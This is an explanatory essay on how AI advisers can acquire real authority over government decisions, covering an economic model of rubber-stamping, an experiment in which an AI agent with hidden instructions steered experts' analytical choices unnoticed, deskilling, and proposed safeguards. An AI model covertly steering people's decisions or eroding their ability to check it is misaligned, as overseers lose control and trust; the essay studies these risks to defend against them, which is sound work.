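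Goldhaber lists several reasons for doubt. The advisers might flatter their users or give advice that nobody can check. Companies that build AI have a reason to play down its dangers, and the makers of dishonest advisers will also call their products truthful. Trustworthy advisers may also take longer to build than merely clever ones. Goldhaber insists that nobody should design the advisers to favour a particular policy, because rivals would have no reason to believe them.

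Rivals have come to accept shared advice before, without AI. In 1985 European leaders were still accusing the United States of "scare-mongering" about ozone. The next year a group from NASA and the World Meteorological Organization published an exceptionally detailed review of the evidence, which governments generally accepted as authoritative. Sunstein thinks the review helped prepare the way for the Montreal negotiations. But the European Community still argued at first for waiting, and the final treaty still needed a fund for poorer countries and restrictions on trade.

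## When does advice that is always followed become rule?

An adviser with no vote and no means of enforcement can still end up in control if decision-makers can no longer judge its recommendations. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) explained how this happens among people and introduced the distinction between formal and real authority in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. Shareholders, for example, have limited control over the directors they elect. Directors often defer to top executives, who approve their divisions' projects without much scrutiny.

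### A model of rubber-stamping

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a decision-maker and an adviser each investigate a set of possible projects. The decision-maker has probability *E* of learning every project's payoffs, and the adviser has probability *e*. If the decision-maker learns them, she picks the project she prefers, whatever the adviser proposes. If only the adviser learns them, he proposes the project he prefers and she accepts it, because some of the other projects would be disastrous and she cannot tell which. If neither learns them, no project is undertaken. The adviser's proposal therefore prevails with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

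Suppose a minister's officials do enough analysis to bring *E* to 0.6, and the adviser's *e* is 0.7. The adviser prevails in 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% of decisions. Then an AI system takes over the advising and *e* rises to 0.95. The officials see how good its advice is and do less analysis, until *E* falls to 0.1. The adviser now prevails in about 86% of decisions, although no law has changed and the minister can still overrule any proposal.

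| | Officials do their own analysis | Officials rely on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Minister's own favourite | 60% | 10% |
| Adviser's proposal | 28% | 85.5% |
| Nothing, because nobody knows enough | 12% | 4.5% |
| Value to the minister if the adviser's proposals are worth 90% of her favourites | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Value to the minister if they are worth 50% of her favourites | 0.74 | 0.53 |

The last two rows set the value of the minister's favourite project at 1 and leave out the cost of analysis. They show that losing control can be harmless, or even slightly beneficial, when the adviser's aims are close to the minister's. The change makes her worse off if the adviser's proposals are worth less than about 87% of her favourites, unless her savings on analysis make up the difference.

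In the model, officials would also do less analysis without anybody planning it. If the adviser's proposals are worth a fraction *a* of what the minister's favourites are worth, she gains 1 − *ea* from each extra point of *E*. When *a* is 0.9, she gains 0.37 with the old adviser and 0.145 with the AI. A better adviser therefore weakens the case for paying analysts to check it. With fewer analysts, the ministry is also less likely to notice if *a* is really 0.5 rather than 0.9.

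Aghion and Tirole saw an advantage in not checking too much, because people put more effort into proposals when they do not expect their superiors to overrule them. A government can check an AI system's proposals as often as it likes without discouraging the system, but its officials still need this encouragement. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) describes a later model in which an organisation may refuse to hand decisions to an AI that performs better than its staff, because handing them over would give the staff less reason to develop their own judgement.

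### An experiment with coin flips

To find out whether a minister or her adviser is in control, one has to know what she would have done if the advice had been different.

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin). Each of 50 specialists in estimating a programme's effects from data evaluated an advice service for farmers with the help of an AI coding agent, then recommended whether to expand or end the service. They had to make four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. One, as *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) explains, was whether to measure crops per hectare or per dollar of operating costs. For each decision, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case it could for that option, and the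 participants did not know it had been chosen at random.

On the analytical decisions, they chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The agent's preference on the final recommendation had a much smaller effect, about 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But its preferences on the four earlier decisions were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common one. An organisation that asks a person to approve only the final result may therefore be checking too late.

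When asked to justify their choices, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

Both options were defensible, so a busy analyst might reasonably accept the agent's preference. The farmers were fictional, so a careless choice would harm nobody. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the researchers registered their plan only after 17 participants had started. American judges, who had information and habits of their own, rejected advice far more often. The experiment shows how much an adviser can decide when the expert starts without a firm opinion, as is common in policy analysis.

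The agent's preferences came from hidden instructions, so whoever wrote those instructions had real authority over most of the analysis. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues more generally that AI moves power to the people who design and configure it, and assumes that an AI agent has no interest in gaining authority for itself. That assumption fits this experiment well enough, but it is a large one to make about future systems.

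Advice has become rule when the people with the right to decide would have adopted the opposite advice just as readily and have no practical way to find out which was better. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets a similar standard for human approval, requiring that the person be able to inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for more checks, and overrule the recommendation. A legislature that always accepts engineers' load calculations meets this standard as long as it could hire another engineer to redo them.

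### Options, deadlines, skill and blame

An adviser can gain control by choosing which options to show. The committee in the made-up school district wanted an 8:30 start but preferred anything up to 9:30 to the current start time. If an AI adviser favours late starts and presents 9:25 as the only workable alternative, the committee will accept it, although it is nearly an hour later than the committee wants. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) makes this point about managers, who can sign off every decision and still lose real authority to a system that proposes the options.

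The best evidence comes from school budget elections in Oregon, where voters could only accept or reject the budget their school board proposed, and a rejection could leave the district with a much lower one. The political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal found around 1980 that boards obtained more money where rejection would leave the district with less. Boards influenced spending by choosing the proposal, even though voters made the final decision.

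Deadlines, by contrast, reduce the time for checking. Aghion and Tirole give the example of company directors who see the annual report only when it is finished and then have little choice but to approve it. AI could make this more common by producing proposals faster than people can read them. Suppose an office has 40 hours a week for checking and each proposal takes four, so it can check ten. If the number of proposals rises from 17 to 100 a week, the share it can check, and therefore *E*, falls from about 0.6 to 0.1, even if everyone works as hard as before. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls it crucial to establish how many AI agents one expert can reliably oversee.

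Emergencies leave even less time. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, said in a Harvard lecture that he expected much of the governance of advanced AI to "be built in a state of crisis", according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). This is a forecast, and the evidence that deadlines increase deference to AI in government is still thinner than the evidence about options.

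If officials stop doing a kind of work, they may also lose the ability to judge it. Something similar may have happened to doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations without AI before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% afterwards. The doctors' patients or workload may also have changed, so the AI may not explain the whole drop.

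An Anthropic experiment found a similar effect among people who were still learning. It randomly assigned software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming tool with or without AI help. Those with help scored 50% on a later test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for the others. Neither result is about policy analysts, but an analyst who has never built a budget forecast without AI will probably find it hard to notice a bad one.

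Officials may also follow advice they think is wrong because they expect more blame if they reject it and their own choice fails. Suppose an official thinks the AI's plan has a 60% chance of failing and another plan has a 40% chance. If the AI's plan fails, she can say that she followed the system, and she receives one unit of blame. If she rejects it and the other plan fails, she receives two. Her expected blame is 0.6 units for the AI's plan and 0.8 for the other, so she chooses the worse plan to protect herself.

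Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested part of this in 2021 by asking 2,000 American adults to judge doctors whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI recommended the usual treatment, doctors who followed it faced less blame than doctors who rejected it. When the AI recommended something unusual, doctors who rejected it and gave the usual treatment got no similar protection. Politicians answer to voters rather than juries, and voters who distrust AI might blame a minister for following it, which would give ministers a reason to reject its advice.

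### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026, after weeks of growing argument, the heads of the largest AI companies debated in public whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. In a lecture at Harvard, Ball had attacked what he called a "silent consensus" that AI will take over the running of society. He said people in the industry shared it because they thought this inevitable, not because they thought it good. He published the lecture on 18 November as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), giving his own opinion, not OpenAI's. A week earlier, Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, had quoted an unnamed person building AI at a large laboratory who saw no alternative to rule by a hopefully benevolent AI. He did not prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying.

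Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 25 November, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that a common view inside Anthropic favoured handing some decisions to superintelligent systems. Unnamed sources described a consensus among some employees that humanity will do this, and in many cases should. Supporters argue that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than people can, refusing to give it control becomes irrational, or even unethical. They compare this with self-driving cars, which they think should replace most human driving once the evidence shows that they are safer.

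Mills attributed part of this view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

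Rival executives took the opposite side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future".

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he compared the question with old arguments for autocracy. He wrote that people should not give up self-determination even if a central authority made decisions more efficiently, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished AI that governs society, which he called a terrible idea, from AI that completes a task such as designing a cancer drug. He thought automating more of these tasks was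 clearly desirable in many cases, but he would consider limits on letting AI build its successors or displace workers too quickly.

He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, agreed with him about the slogans (Constantin, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, 2026). Axios stood by its reporting, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Five days later, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman made a more specific proposal that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin,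 *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

The executives hardly disagree about formal authority, since all of them say that people should go on governing. It is harder to say how much real authority will shift as their products improve. Amodei's distinction works well for a car, because the passenger chooses the destination and anyone can count the crashes. It works less well for drafting a national budget, which an AI system might do from beginning to end but which consists largely of decisions about how to govern. In Anthropic's own experiment, which used an ordinary data analysis task, hidden preferences about method did much to determine a policy recommendation.

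The rivals' promise of human control has the same gap. A minister who can overrule every proposal but understands only one in ten has only formal control, and none of the companies has said how it would prevent this. If competition also penalises governments and companies that slow down to check, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, good intentions at the laboratories will not be enough to keep people in control.

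### Rival models

Consulting a second AI system is the most obvious protection against an adviser that controls the options. Rival models provided this protection in the American "datawars". *Behavioural feasible set* cites the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, who argue that advocates give selective information, but that competition between them limits this because the losing side can appeal.

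Two AI systems may not compete in this way unless somebody makes them. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) asked two different agents whether immigration reduces support for social policy, a question that 71 teams of human researchers had already studied. The human teams' estimates varied with their attitudes to immigration. Both agents produced an average effect of −0.008 standard deviations, and giving them an anti-immigration belief moved both averages only to −0.007.

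A stated belief did not distort the estimates, which is reassuring. But if two systems agree this closely, the second is a weak check on the first. Suppose each misses a serious flaw in a plan 20% of the time. Both will miss it only 4% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 20% of the time if they always make the same mistakes. A competing system from another supplier should still help against preferences that somebody has written into one system's instructions.

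The main drawback of consulting a second system is the extra reading time, which makes deadlines harder to meet. A ministry can limit this by asking the second system for the strongest option the first left out, rather than another full report. The school committee would then have heard about the 8:30 option.

### Reasons and records

Published reasons are supposed to let outsiders see how a decision was made. Asking officials to write them is unreliable, because most of the analysts in the coin-flip experiment presented the agent's arguments as their own. An automatic record of the whole exchange would be more reliable. Turner suggests also instructing the AI to point out each judgement call and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently, which would let people see the options before anyone has chosen.

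In *Policy-as-Skill*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) tested how much good records improve the advice itself. Their software gives a language model the relevant rules, flags cases that need human review, and records the evidence and rule version behind every answer. They tried it on 600 tasks, such as deciding whether a proposed use of data complied with a policy.

| | Same model with documents to consult | With full records | With full records and fixed rules |
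|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 49.8% | 53.8% | 61.2% |
| Choosing which cases need human review (1 is perfect) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Completeness of the record (1 is complete) | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The records were complete even though 46% of the decisions were wrong. Records help people see afterwards what went wrong, and the better choice of cases for review should help officials use their limited checking time well, but neither makes the advice trustworthy.

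Adding fixed rules that could override the model corrected 181 wrong decisions but made 137 right ones wrong. Accuracy rose by 59 percentage points on recognising conflicts between policies, where the right answer was always to ask for review, but fell by 23 points on classifying risks. The model was small, the policies were mostly invented, and one expert decided the right answers. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also used errors on the same tasks to improve their software, so it might do worse on new ones.

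### Staff who can do the work themselves

Independent analysts raise *E* directly, which counters the effects of deadlines and the loss of skill. If new staff raised *E* from 0.1 to 0.4 and the AI stayed as good as before, the AI's proposals would prevail in 57% of decisions instead of 86%. The minister would gain about 0.16 if those proposals were worth half as much as her favourite proposals, but only about 0.04 if they were worth 90% as much. A government should therefore spend the most on its own analysts where it is least sure what its AI adviser has been built to favour, such as on contracts that affect the AI's supplier.

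The Congressional Budget Office is the best precedent, though following it requires a permanent staff. Analysts who spend all day approving AI output would soon lose their skills, as the Polish doctors did, so they need to handle some cases without AI. Those cases will take longer, and the results will occasionally be worse.

Asking staff for their own answer before they see the AI's takes fewer resources. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared ordinary explanations with methods like this one, which make people think before accepting advice. People accepted wrong advice less often with these methods, but the better a method worked, the less they liked it. If an office makes the practice optional, few staff will probably keep it up.

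### The right to contest a decision

People affected by a decision often know something the adviser does not, and unlike officials, they don't have to agree with the adviser to protect their careers. A right of appeal can therefore expose mistakes that everyone inside the government had reasons to leave alone. Appeals take time, and delay can be serious in an emergency, but if an action is reversible, the government can act first and hear the appeal afterwards.

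Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows how a right to contest advice can fail. From 2015 the government used an automated calculation, much simpler than modern AI, to demand repayments from people on benefits. It spread their annual income evenly across the year, which produced false debts for people with irregular work. Some people appealed to a tribunal and won, and in 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, found that the method had no legal basis. The department did not appeal against such rulings, which were not public, and kept using the method on everyone else until late 2019. The government later agreed to refund about A$720 million. A right to contest advice needs a rule that a successful challenge reopens every similar case, or at least that the ruling becomes public.

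### AI that looks for common ground

AI can also help a group write its own options instead of choosing from an adviser's. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might support, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system shows the group the draft with the best predicted ranking overall, the members criticise it, and the system revises it.

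More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. Participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. Members' opinions also moved closer together after they used the machine, but not when they only read one another's opinions. The revised statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms instead of just repeating the majority's position. Results were similar in an online assembly chosen to represent the British population.

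Andrew Konya and colleagues (2025) report a harder test of related methods, with about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. The process produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84% of the participants on each side supported. Peacebuilders are much readier than most people to look for agreement, and the study had no comparison group. But the participants had a great deal at stake, and the process took place during a war.

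A statement that everyone can accept may be vague or factually wrong. The process also takes far longer than asking a chatbot what to do. The machine selects which draft the group sees, so it has some of the power over options that it is meant to return to the group. Participants could keep more of that power by seeing the rejected drafts and proposing their own. Even then, the group's answer can affect policy only if a government wants it.

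### The CRAFT principles applied to a school timetable

Officials who want one set of rules for all this could start with *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, July 2026), a short proposal from South Africa. It sets out five principles for policymakers: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. The table applies them to a district that, like Boston's, uses AI to plan school start times. The examples and costs are illustrative.

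| Principle | What the district would do | What it protects against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Choose the system deliberately and keep planners who can work without it | Loss of skill | Salaries and slower work |
| Rigour | Check the results against bus records and ask specialists | Approval without understanding | Time before each vote |
| Accountability | Name one official who answers for the timetable | Officials blaming the system | A more cautious official |
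| Fairness | Find out which families the data leave out, and ask them | A narrow set of options | More meetings |
| Transparency | Announce that AI proposed the times and did not merely polish the letter | Hidden influence | Possible public distrust |

Nobody has yet tested whether offices that follow these principles make better decisions. The principle of control has the most support from other research, because it requires that an institution still be able to do the work without the model. It also addresses a danger that training cannot fix, which is that a government may come to depend on a system it never really chose. Fourie and colleagues warn that this can happen because AI tools are often switched on by default, under terms the supplier can change without notice.

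Checking an AI's claims against the original sources helps less than it seems to. It will catch an invented figure, but both options in the coin-flip experiment would have passed. Fourie and colleagues compare a language model to a calculator that gives plausible rather than exact answers. This comparison encourages people to look for errors, but in the experiment the agent mainly influenced choices where neither answer was an error.

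Accountability could increase deference. A named official who expects to be blamed for a bad timetable has a strong reason to stay close to the AI's recommendation. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* warns that such a person may also be blamed for results they had no real power to change. The district could reduce both problems by giving the official enough time and staff to reject the timetable, and by requiring written reasons whether the official accepts or rejects it.

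Fourie and colleagues want fuller disclosure the more AI contributes to a policy's substance. Their own paper states that a language model helped to collect and combine the sources, criticised key parts and wrote the first draft of the summary table. But most of the analysts in the coin-flip experiment did not mention the agent when they explained their choices, so an official could write an equally honest statement and still leave out the most important influence. For the timetable, the district would do better to publish the instructions it gave the AI and every start time the AI considered, including those it dropped before any official saw them.
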